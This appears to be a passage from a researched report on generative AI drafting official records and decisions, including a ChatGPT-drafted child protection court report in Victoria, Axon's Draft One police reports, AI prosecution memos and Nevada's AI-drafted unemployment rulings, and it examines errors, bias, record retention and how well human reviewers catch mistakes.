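The study was also limited because its notes came from one council and were much shorter than a full care record. Llama 3 had tidied and rewritten the notes before summarising them, which could have helped its score. Rickman points out that other researchers also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma, but that a study of summaries of Wikipedia content found more gender bias in Llama 3. Results from one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

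Both 2024 models were small for their time (7 and 8 billion parameters) and are now old. The closest later test, *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, used GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's tools. The researchers swapped the gender in 50 real heart patients' notes and asked for likely diagnoses. They concluded that the model reinforces an old bias, but they measured diagnoses, not summaries. Rickman published the code, so a council could run the original test on whatever tool it is buying.

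The commentary *Sex and gender in digital mental health* misreports Rickman's result when it describes Gemma as softening women's records into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". In Rickman's counts, Gemma used more mental health words for men. It was BART that favoured "emotional" for women, and BART used "anxious" almost entirely for men. The commentary is still right that choosing a model is a clinical decision if one model has the bias and another doesn't.

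### The doll in the court report

The consequences in Rickman's study are hypothetical, but in Victoria, Australia, a report with the same kind of fault went to court. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, describes the case in detail.

When child protection workers in Victoria believe a child isn't safe at home, they can apply to the Children's Court. They support the application with a report on the risks the child faces and how well the parents can care for the child. Around September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to draft such a report about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child.

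The report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll as a strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that supported the child's development. That passage also described the adults' behaviour only as "alleged misconduct". The department told the regulator that this wording played down the risk to the child.

The report included the doll and what the father did with it, so a reviewer looking only for missing facts would have passed it. The error was in the framing, and two passages of the report contradicted each other, so a careful reader could have caught it without opening the case file.

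The regulator concluded that the worker had entered the case information and that ChatGPT failed to understand it. But the worker said they used ChatGPT partly to turn bullet points into full paragraphs. If they pasted in only the bullet points on family strengths, and one mentioned toys, ChatGPT may never have received the passage about the doll, and only the worker could have connected the toys to that passage. Nobody can settle this, because the department could see who had opened the ChatGPT website but not what they typed there.

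The worker said they checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where needed so that it was relevant and made sense. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a hearing, one of the department's legal representatives read it and noticed strange language and a weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

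The regulator found that the faulty report did not change the department's decisions or the court's. The court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders, which probably helped. The same passage might have done more damage in a case that was still open.

The legal representative was also lucky that the draft contained clues that AI wrote it: American spellings, overly elaborate sentences and some that made no sense. Newer models write more smoothly and will use Australian spelling if asked, so a reviewer can't count on such clues today.

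### How many other reports?

The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them (about 13%), in documents including court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The regulator's examples include praise for a parent's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing".

The 13% figure is rough because the reviewers judged by style and sometimes disagreed. They often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's existing problems with thin risk assessments. A worker who polished the drafts would have escaped detection, and one whose own style was flowery might have been wrongly flagged. The reviewers judged that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the original report. The regulator looked at nine examples and agreed.

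Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied. The visits could have been for any purpose, but the department knew little about how its staff were using the tool.

The department had also given staff little help. It briefed managers on the risks in May 2023 but did not issue guidance to all staff until 25 October, after the worker had used ChatGPT on the report. That guidance warned against using such tools for child protection questions. The regulator thought the content was broadly sound but decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

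### The ban

In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use outside AI text tools for their work, and to block 15 specific tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly. The department also had to look out for similar new tools, keep staff off Microsoft 365 Copilot, and report to the regulator on how well the measures were working. Ignoring the order would have been a criminal offence. The regulator acknowledged that models might improve, and said the department could apply to lift the blocks early if it had very strong evidence.

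The department accepted that it had broken two privacy principles, on the accuracy and security of personal information, and promised to carry out the order. But its secretary, Peta McCannon, called the episode an isolated incident and wrote that the investigation had not found that any staff used generative AI for sensitive work. The regulator replied that it had found the opposite. The department had a stronger case when it said that nobody could be certain what the worker had typed into ChatGPT. The regulator had reached its finding on the balance of probabilities, partly because colleagues said the worker had entered clients' names when showing them the tool.

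A month later, an opposition member asked in the state parliament whether the department had identified every document that staff might have drafted with AI. The minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, said she had asked the department the same question, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024). She answered that it was following the regulator's recommendations, which didn't require it to find the old documents.

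The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026. Unless the regulator has renewed the order, the department can now decide whether to keep them.

### AI note-taking in British social work

British councils were adopting AI note-takers while Victoria was blocking chatbots. These tools record a visit or meeting, transcribe it and draft a case note or assessment for the social worker to approve. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, names two of them: Minute, built for councils by the UK government's own AI team, and Magic Notes, from the company Beam.

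By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Christian charity CARE. The Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 for its report *Scribe and Prejudice*, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation on social care law.

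Many of the social workers liked the tools and said they saved time. They also accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote. But *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026), the Probation Institute's digest of the research, reports that social workers' views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and on what having a "human in the loop" meant. It also reports that some spent minutes checking a record while others spent hours.

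The two groups are probably checking in different ways. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's visit produces about 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. In a few minutes, someone can read the finished note and compare it with their memory of the visit, but they can't check it against the transcript. With an hour or two, they can read the transcript and replay parts of the recording as well.

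Relying on memory is reasonable because the social worker was in the room and may notice an omission that someone with only the summary could not, such as the daughter's worry about the stairs. But memory fades, and when a worker writes up Monday's visits on Friday, a fluent note may fill gaps in their memory. The manager who approves the assessment usually wasn't at the visit.

CARE reports that official records have included false warnings that a person had thoughts of suicide. Such an error could prompt an unnecessary crisis visit, and later workers might treat the person as a suicide risk for years without knowing where the warning came from. A social worker who had been at the original visit should have caught the mistake in a few minutes, so its presence in a record suggests that some checks are very light.

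No one knows how often this happens. Thirty-nine interviews can't establish a rate, though they can show that the problem exists, and people may not know which errors they missed. Researchers have measured how many planted mistakes clinicians catch, but the interviews can't provide that figure for social workers. The Institute called councils' own approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

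Social workers' notes can also become evidence when a family court decides where a child should live. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that the tools are "impacting the integrity of written documents". Parents and their lawyers can read and challenge a report filed with the court, a chance asylum claimants don't have with their summaries. But if the council has deleted the recording, they may have little to challenge the report with.

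Guidance on AI in social care is being published faster than measurements of its effects. Research in Practice, a training organisation for social care, worked with 22 councils on practical resources for its Department for Education project, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*. On 20 November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) encouraged more care services to adopt digital tools.

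That title assumes that the time saved will go to the people receiving care. Three days earlier, Eichler (2026) had reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace the posts the county council was cutting. If councils use the time saved to employ fewer people, each remaining social worker will have more notes to approve, and those who now spend hours checking will find it hard to continue.

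## Police reports and prosecutors' charging memos

In April 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced Draft One, a tool much like the social workers' note-takers. It turns the audio from an officer's camera into the narrative of a police report, the part that describes what happened. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the report is often the only official record of an incident and that it shapes decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargaining.

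### How a recording becomes a report

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft, according to Axon's user guide. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the system in which the officer first entered the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. GPT-4 then wrote a narrative in a standard order, from the date and time through the officer's actions to the grounds for suspicion.

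The draft has bracketed gaps where the officer can add what they saw, though they can delete the brackets without filling them in. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and that it matches their recollection, and pastes the text into the report. A supervisor, often a sergeant, then approves the report.

Axon offers several safeguards against officers signing Draft One reports without reading them. Adams and colleagues list gaps that officers must fill, deliberate errors for them to find, and a minimum amount of text that they must write themselves. Each department's administrators configure the settings, so the work required of officers may vary widely between departments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that opposes the tool, investigated it in 2025 and found that departments also differ on whether the finished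 report discloses the use of AI, and that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

If Axon logged how many of its deliberate errors officers remove, a department could track how often its officers catch errors, though only errors of the kind Axon inserts. Axon does not seem to have published such a figure.

### What the microphone picks up

EFF notes that Draft One works from the dialogue and ignores the video. If a suspect silently throws a bag over a fence, or a driver's breath smells of alcohol, the draft will leave it out unless somebody mentions it.

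Because the drafts are based on audio, police in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, and to record a spoken summary. This makes the drafts more accurate, but it also makes the report depend heavily on the officer's commentary. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for his waistband," that movement goes into the draft. If the video shows the man pulling up his trousers, the draft will leave that out unless someone says it aloud, and only the officer has been trained to do so.

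The microphone also picks up things that don't belong in the officer's account. The Associated Press (2024) described a draft that drew on nearly an hour of sound and radio chatter from an Oklahoma City sergeant's search with his dog. A colleague's remark over the radio can enter a report this way, and the officer then signs it as their own recollection. EFF asks whether the software would record a suspect's "yeah", meant only to show they are listening, as agreement or even a confession.

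During a police call in Heber City, Utah, a television was playing *The Princess and the Frog*, and the AI draft of the report said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) treats this as the safest kind of error because nobody would sign such a report. Changing "reached toward his waistband" to "reached into his waistband" is much easier to miss and could help justify a search or a shooting.

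Axon also sells some of the equipment that appears in these reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that vendors have an interest in keeping unflattering details about their own products out of the text. Stanley presents this as a risk and does not claim that any company has done it. Anyone with the drafts and the recordings could test for it, for example by checking how often the drafts mention Taser failures that appear in the recordings.

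### Time saved and quality

Axon's launch publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said colleagues spent 82% less time on reports. Adams and colleagues tested the tool in Manchester in 2024, randomly assigning 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write as usual. They registered their analysis plan in advance and timed each of the 755 reports the officers filed, from opening the template to submitting the report.

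Draft One made no significant difference to how long reports took. In the main analysis, reports by officers who had the tool took about 30 minutes less, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more, which is too wide to be very informative. The recorded times varied enormously, probably because officers sometimes leave a report open and go back on patrol. A second analysis is more informative because it uses a logarithmic scale, which gives very long reports less weight. It estimates a saving of about 2%, with an interval from 20% shorter to 20% longer. This rules out a saving close to 82%, but a modest one is still possible.

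One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of the report. Officers also enter data about every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already used templates for common calls. Draft One could have sped up the writing without much reducing the total time spent on each report.

Officers often feel that it helps anyway. In RTI International's podcast for justice professionals, *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that about half of the officers who used the tool in the trial thought it had saved them time. This is a reason to be careful with the time savings reported in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by developers of such a system, in which users estimated that they saved about 22 minutes per report.

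Other evidence on time is mostly discouraging. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reported that reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time officers saved. In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a different tool that turned interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports hallucinations and statements that were harder to read than the ones officers wrote. In a summary that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published, Adams says the British evaluators found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

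Studies disagree on the quality of AI-assisted reports. In the developers' paper, experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones had used the system, and rated the assisted reports higher on terminology and coherence. In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (Adams et al., 2026), 92 supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports rated 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. They found no overall difference in quality, but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

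That accuracy result is suggestive at best. The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed, rather than checking them against the footage. Accuracy was also one of six qualities they rated, and a p-value of 0.038 would not remain significant after correcting for six tests.

The approval decisions are better evidence of how well supervisors work as a safeguard. Supervisors approved only about 22% of the reports, so they were not approving them automatically. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that does not use the video, but approved them at the same rate as the others. They also did no better than chance at identifying which reports AI had helped write. A department therefore cannot rely on sergeants to spot these drafts and check them more closely.

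### What the officer remembers

An officer can check an AI draft against memory, but this works only if the draft has not altered that memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written report, which for some of them contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it. Telling people to actively look for errors or showing them body-camera footage largely prevented this.

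Those participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there would probably resist the errors better. Even so, Draft One prompts officers to state that the report matches their recollection, and that statement is less reliable if they read the draft before trying to recall the incident. Adams suggests that officers first write notes or an outline, have the model turn them into prose, and then edit every sentence.

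### The missing drafts

Axon's Draft One did not keep its drafts, so nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could say how often officers sign them unedited. EFF found that the draft disappeared when an officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed.

Many departments could not count the reports they had written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure line on every such report, and a search for that line found more than 3,000 reports between December 2024 and March 2025. That is heavy use, but calculating a usage rate would require the total number of reports, and the count doesn't show how much officers edited the drafts.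 Axon did track which reports used the tool, and it exported the list for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

An Axon product manager told police at a roundtable that the company discards drafts "by design" and that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". According to Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied to EFF that Draft One works the way police always have, with departments saving only the final report and the officer responsible for all of it.

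When an officer uses Draft One, their edits are the main evidence that they read the draft, and discarding the draft destroys that evidence. Axon is right that an officer who types a report also leaves no record of deleted sentences, but nobody needs that record to know whether the officer read a report they wrote themselves. EFF makes the related point that, unlike a typed report, a Draft One report has two authors.

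### Laws that require disclosure or drafts

Utah passed a law in March 2025 that requires notice when police use AI to generate reports, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). The law took effect that May. California went further with Senate Bill 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1.

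Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, each AI-assisted report must name the program and prominently disclose its use. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. EFF pointed out that Axon's Draft One, as then designed, could not comply. Axon has apparently changed it since, because its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the administrators' tools.

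California departments that use these tools should now hold eleven months of drafts, but none seems to have published a comparison with the signed reports, and the law doesn't require one. The law defines the first draft as the AI's initial text, so if an officer generates three versions and adopts the third, the agency may keep only the first, and the officer will appear to have edited far more than they did. The draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, which probably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that an officer who changed a sentence contradicted themselves.

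Police reports may be the best place to measure how often officials catch errors in AI drafts, because there is a recording of the event, which a benefits office doesn't have when it decides a claim over a lost job. A department could take a random sample of 200 reports, compare each draft with the footage, and count how many of the errors and omissions remained in the signed version.

Rules elsewhere vary widely. SmarterArticles reports that Wyoming, where three departments are testing AI for reports, has no law requiring either disclosure or retention. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses AI-assisted narratives. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department, which had banned officers from using AI to write reports, asked vendors in July 2026 for information on such tools.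 *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that in November prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, were warning police agencies about AI in their narratives.

California's definition covers software that drafts from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an officer who types a few notes into a chatbot, and state laws like this don't govern federal agents. In a November 2025 ruling on immigration agents' use of force, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report from a brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate when compared with the footage. With so little input, ChatGPT would have had to fill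 in much of the account based on how such reports usually read.

### The prosecutor's memo

Prosecutors usually first learn of a case from a police report. They check whether the arrest was lawful and then decide whether to file charges, send the person to a diversion programme such as drug treatment, or drop the case. Many write a memo explaining their decision, and companies now sell tools that draft it. One company promises that its tool will cut a day of work to an hour.

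Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo drafts charging memos from police reports. They took 20 real reports on shoplifting and drug arrests from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and made a second version of each with a legal flaw added. The flaw was minor in 8 reports, moderate in 4 and severe in 8, where it undermined the whole case. They varied the suspect's name and race 30 ways and wrote four prompts, a short and a detailed one from a prosecutor and the same from a defence lawyer. Running every combination 30 times gave about 144,000 responses. Each contained a memo and a score out of 100, with a score above 50 meaning that charges should be filed.

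The researchers had expected racial bias and found almost none. Making the suspect White instead of Black moved the score by less than half a point. Instead, the model recommended prosecution nearly everywhere. These are the average scores that their regression predicts:

| Prompt | No added flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
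| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Defence, detailed | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

Only a severe flaw changed the score much. With a short prompt, the average score still favored filing charges even when the flaw was severe, which matters because a busy lawyer will probably write a short prompt.

Some of the memos were plainly bad. In one report, officers stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably throw out that evidence, but the memo recommended prosecution, citing the "seriousness of the offense". Another memo predicted cocaine possession charges even though it noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. Of the memos that noted a legal problem, 36% still recommended prosecution. That figure is rough because the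 researchers found these memos by searching for words such as "unconstitutional" and "weak", but not "unlawful" or "Fourth Amendment".

The high scores for ordinary cases are harder to interpret. A student with a marijuana vape scored 68.5 and someone accused of shoplifting $13 of goods scored 70.9, and the researchers note that many prosecutors' offices would divert or drop such cases. But others would charge them, the prompts did not include any office's policy, and no human prosecutors scored the same reports for comparison. The defence results are also weaker evidence of bias than they look, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a defence lawyer would want an honest answer even if it was bad news.

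GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old. Current models would very likely catch the flyers, so the scores in the table should not be taken to describe tools on sale now. The researchers reply that newer models will have their own leanings, which will stay hidden unless somebody tests for them. That seems right, and the test is inexpensive. Before buying a tool, an office could run the test on its own closed cases, with its charging policy in the prompt.

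No prosecutor took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show that such memos change charging decisions. The researchers expect them to, through automation bias, and point out that prosecutors may carry several hundred open felony cases at once. But a report on a shoplifting arrest may be only a paragraph or a page long, so reading it before the memo would take a few minutes and expose most flaws like the one involving the flyer. The danger is greatest in an office that buys the tool so that its lawyers can skip reading the report.

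Reading the report won't help if the report itself is flawed. In another of the test cases, officers stopped a car, impounded it and found white powder, but the report gave no reason for the stop. When an officer writes a report from scratch, that omission is a warning that there may have been no lawful reason. If Draft One wrote the narrative, the report would look the same whether the officer saw a broken tail light but never mentioned it aloud or had no reason for the stop. A prosecutor who doesn't know how the report was written can't tell which happened, and a model drafting the memo from that report is even less likely to detect the difference.

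## Unemployment appeals in Nevada and insurance claims

In 2026 Nevada began using a Google model to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. Each draft recommends a result, as the charging memos in the prosecution experiment did, but it is also the text of the ruling for an official to sign.

### From the hearing to the signature

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) decides who gets unemployment benefits. A claimant who disagrees can appeal to a referee, who acts much like a judge. In the invented bakery case, the worker and her employer would both testify over Zoom. Until 2026, the referee would then have reviewed the evidence, found the relevant law and written a decision, all within 30 days.

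Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* and Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describe the new process. Software transcribes the hearing and passes the transcript and case documents to the model. The model retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions, then takes about two minutes to draft a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the benefit. The referee checks the findings and the cited law, and signs if they agree. Otherwise, the referee revises the ruling and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

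Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find the model's errors, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people flagged fewer wrong figures when they had to do even the small task of typing in the correct ones. DETR could reduce this effect by investigating a random sample of the rulings that referees sign unchanged, which would also reveal errors that the referees missed.

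The retrieved decisions may also influence the drafts, as past cases did in the experiment with invented policies. If Nevada's referees were too strict during the pandemic, their rulings from that period could make the new drafts stricter.

A draft decision can contain a judgment about which witness to believe, although Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, lists judging credibility among the tasks that the tool leaves to referees. The bakery worker says her supervisor sent her home for good, and the bakery says she quit. A draft that recommends denial depends on the bakery's account, yet it is based on a transcript that doesn't record how either witness behaved. The referee can still decide the other way, but must first reject a fully written ruling.

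### The 90% requirement

DETR began working with Google in September 2023. A state board approved a $1 million contract in August 2024, and the agency planned to launch within months. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported a total price of $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. It also reported that problems in staff tests had delayed the launch. On old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

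AP (2026) carried that report on 10 March, some weeks before the launch. DETR was using the tool by September, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026).

The contract required a 90% success rate, with state workers judging whether each ruling was correct. The state wanted a somewhat higher rate in practice. At exactly 90%, every 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees corrected 80 of them, 20 people would receive a wrong ruling, and if referees corrected only 20, 80 people would. The requirement covers the accuracy of the drafts but not how many errors referees correct.

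A test on 50 old appeals also leaves room for error. A model that got 45 right would pass, but the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The score depends on the mix of cases too. If referees had denied benefits in 35 of the 50 appeals, software that always proposed "deny" would score 70% without reading any of them.

The failure to read every document is the more worrying of the two test errors. A referee can look up a law that the draft cites, but a ruling that leaves out the text message on page 31 of the bakery file looks complete. An appeal to the courts may not correct the omission either. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own on questions of fact. She was worried that a hallucinated fact could survive an appeal this way, and many omissions probably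 could too.

DETR does not appear to have published figures from live use on how accurate the drafts are, how often referees reverse them or how much referees edit them. State senator Dina Neal told Nevada Current that nobody had reviewed cases in which the system failed or automation bias may have occurred. Neal wants an audit and plans a bill for the 2027 session. DETR should already have some of the data, since it said it would investigate every disagreement between referee and draft. A count of those investigations would show how often referees changed the draft's outcome.

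The award entry's figures date from 2025, before the launch. The entry says the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency, but it gives no measure of consistency. It also claims "external validation" from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor is the federal agency that oversees state unemployment insurance.

### Three hours or five minutes

The best-known claim about the tool appeared in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* in June 2024. Carl Stanfield, who ran DETR's information technology, said that reviewing a hearing and writing the decision took three hours on average, and that the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes.

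If the referee spends R minutes reviewing the draft, the new process takes 5 + R minutes instead of 180, a saving of 175 − R minutes. A ruling takes five minutes in total only if the referee spends no time reviewing the draft.

Checking the facts properly means reading the transcript. An hour of speech produces about 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

| Length of hearing | Words in transcript | R for one full reading | Saving (175 − R) |
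|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,250 | 9 minutes | 166 minutes |
| 1 hour | 9,000 | 36 minutes | 139 minutes |
| 2 hours | 18,000 | 72 minutes | 103 minutes |
| 5 hours | 45,000 | 180 minutes | −5 minutes |

The longest hearing Stanfield mentioned was five hours. The loss in that row is misleading, because he also said that writing up a complicated case by hand could take up to a day. If a day means eight hours, a referee who read every word would still save almost five hours. The tool does worst on simple cases. An agency spokesperson said in 2026 that the quickest appeals took 10 minutes by hand, and that reviewing a draft would add 10 to 30 minutes to the five that the AI needs. Those appeals would take 5 to 25 minutes longer with the tool.

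Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the state would get the savings it wanted only "if the review is very cursory". That is true of the five-minute figure but too strong as a general claim. Given DETR's own average of three hours, a referee could read the whole transcript of a one-hour hearing and still finish more than two hours sooner. Even the 75% cut in the award entry would leave 45 minutes per decision, including 40 for review.

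The tool could therefore save time without cutting review short, depending on how long referees spend checking drafts. Stanfield told Route Fifty that they needed three to five minutes to check a draft for errors. That is enough time to read 750 to 1,250 words, or the transcript of five to eight minutes of testimony. The spokesperson's later estimate of 10 to 30 minutes would be enough to read the transcript of a hearing lasting roughly 17 to 50 minutes, if the referee skipped the documents and did not look up the law.

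Stanfield replies to the critics that referees don't need to reread everything: "They participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for." This is a good answer, and a better one than the Home Office can give for a caseworker who reads a summary instead of the transcript. A referee who remembers the bakery worker holding up her phone will notice if the ruling never mentions a text message.

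Referees can best check a draft against their memory of the hearing on the day it takes place. They have 30 days to decide, and after two weeks of similar hearings they may remember the bakery case mainly through the draft. The police-report experiment by Spearing and colleagues found that errors in an AI-written account can impair people's memory of an incident within a day. Attending the hearing also doesn't help a referee notice that the draft cites the wrong law, which was one of the errors in testing.

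DETR could ask referees for a provisional result and the two or three decisive facts right after the hearing, while they remember it best and before they open the draft. This would take a few minutes and would show how often referees change their minds after reading the model's ruling, and in which direction.

The state has less reason to hurry than it did in 2023, when DETR had more than 40,000 appeals waiting. By September 2024, well before it started using the tool, the agency had fewer than 5,000. Most of the reduction must therefore have had other causes, although Route Fifty credits the AI project with clearing the backlog. DETR may still be short of people, since it reported "unforeseen staffing shortages" in July 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. If so, it may well use any time saved to give each referee more cases.

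### What a wrong suggestion does to a caseworker

No one has tested Nevada's referees with and without AI drafts. The nearest experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and they help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims.

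Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps in California. The researchers based the questions on errors that government auditors had found in real cases, and two experts verified each answer. Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance from real model output so that they could control how many were wrong. Some caseworkers got suggestions that were right 53% of the time, some got suggestions that were always right, and the rest got one of eight accuracy levels in between.

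Caseworkers without a chatbot answered an average of 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) averaged 57%, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100%) averaged 76%.

The averages hide the effect of a wrong suggestion. To isolate it, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
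|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

A correct suggestion nearly doubled the share of questions that caseworkers answered correctly, and a wrong one halved it. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, so much of the harm came from over-reliance.

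These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a tool has to be before it helps. On the easy questions, if a chatbot is right with probability p, a caseworker's expected score is 85.4p + 29.7(1 − p). This is higher than the unaided 75% only when p is above about 0.81. Over all 35 questions, the threshold is only about 0.36. A tool therefore has to be more accurate to help people who already know most of the answers than to help people who know little. At the 90% accuracy Nevada requires, the expected score on the easy questions is about 80%, only five points better than working alone.

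A referee who specialises in unemployment law is probably more like a caseworker answering an easy question than one answering a hard question. The threshold of 0.81 is very approximate, though, because it is based on only four easy questions. The referee can also open the file and take half an hour, while participants agreed not to use outside help and spent about 37 seconds on a typical question. But a drafted ruling comes with pages of reasons, which may make it harder to reject than a few lines from a chatbot.

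The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly, though copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it will be a bigger problem than overreliance as models improve. They may be right about caseworkers who advise clients. But in an appeal, a person who receives a bad ruling could lose months of income, and better rulings in other people's cases don't compensate them.

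### Software that flags claims and software that writes

A Nevada referee has at least heard the worker speak, while a doctor who signs a health insurer's denial has usually never met the patient and relies on whatever records the clinic sent.

The best-known case of such signatures involved no generative AI. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether Cigna accepted the tests and procedures on each bill for the diagnosis given, and put claims that did not match into batches for a company doctor to refuse. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the software sped up payment for routine,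 cheap services, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment.

*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, argues that Nevada is importing the same type of model into unemployment benefits. The comparison is apt as a warning about hurried signatures, but PxDx matched codes and gave the doctor nothing to read, whereas a language model produces a summary or a set of reasons that the approver can check against the file. Those reasons can also persuade an approver who would have doubted a bare "deny".

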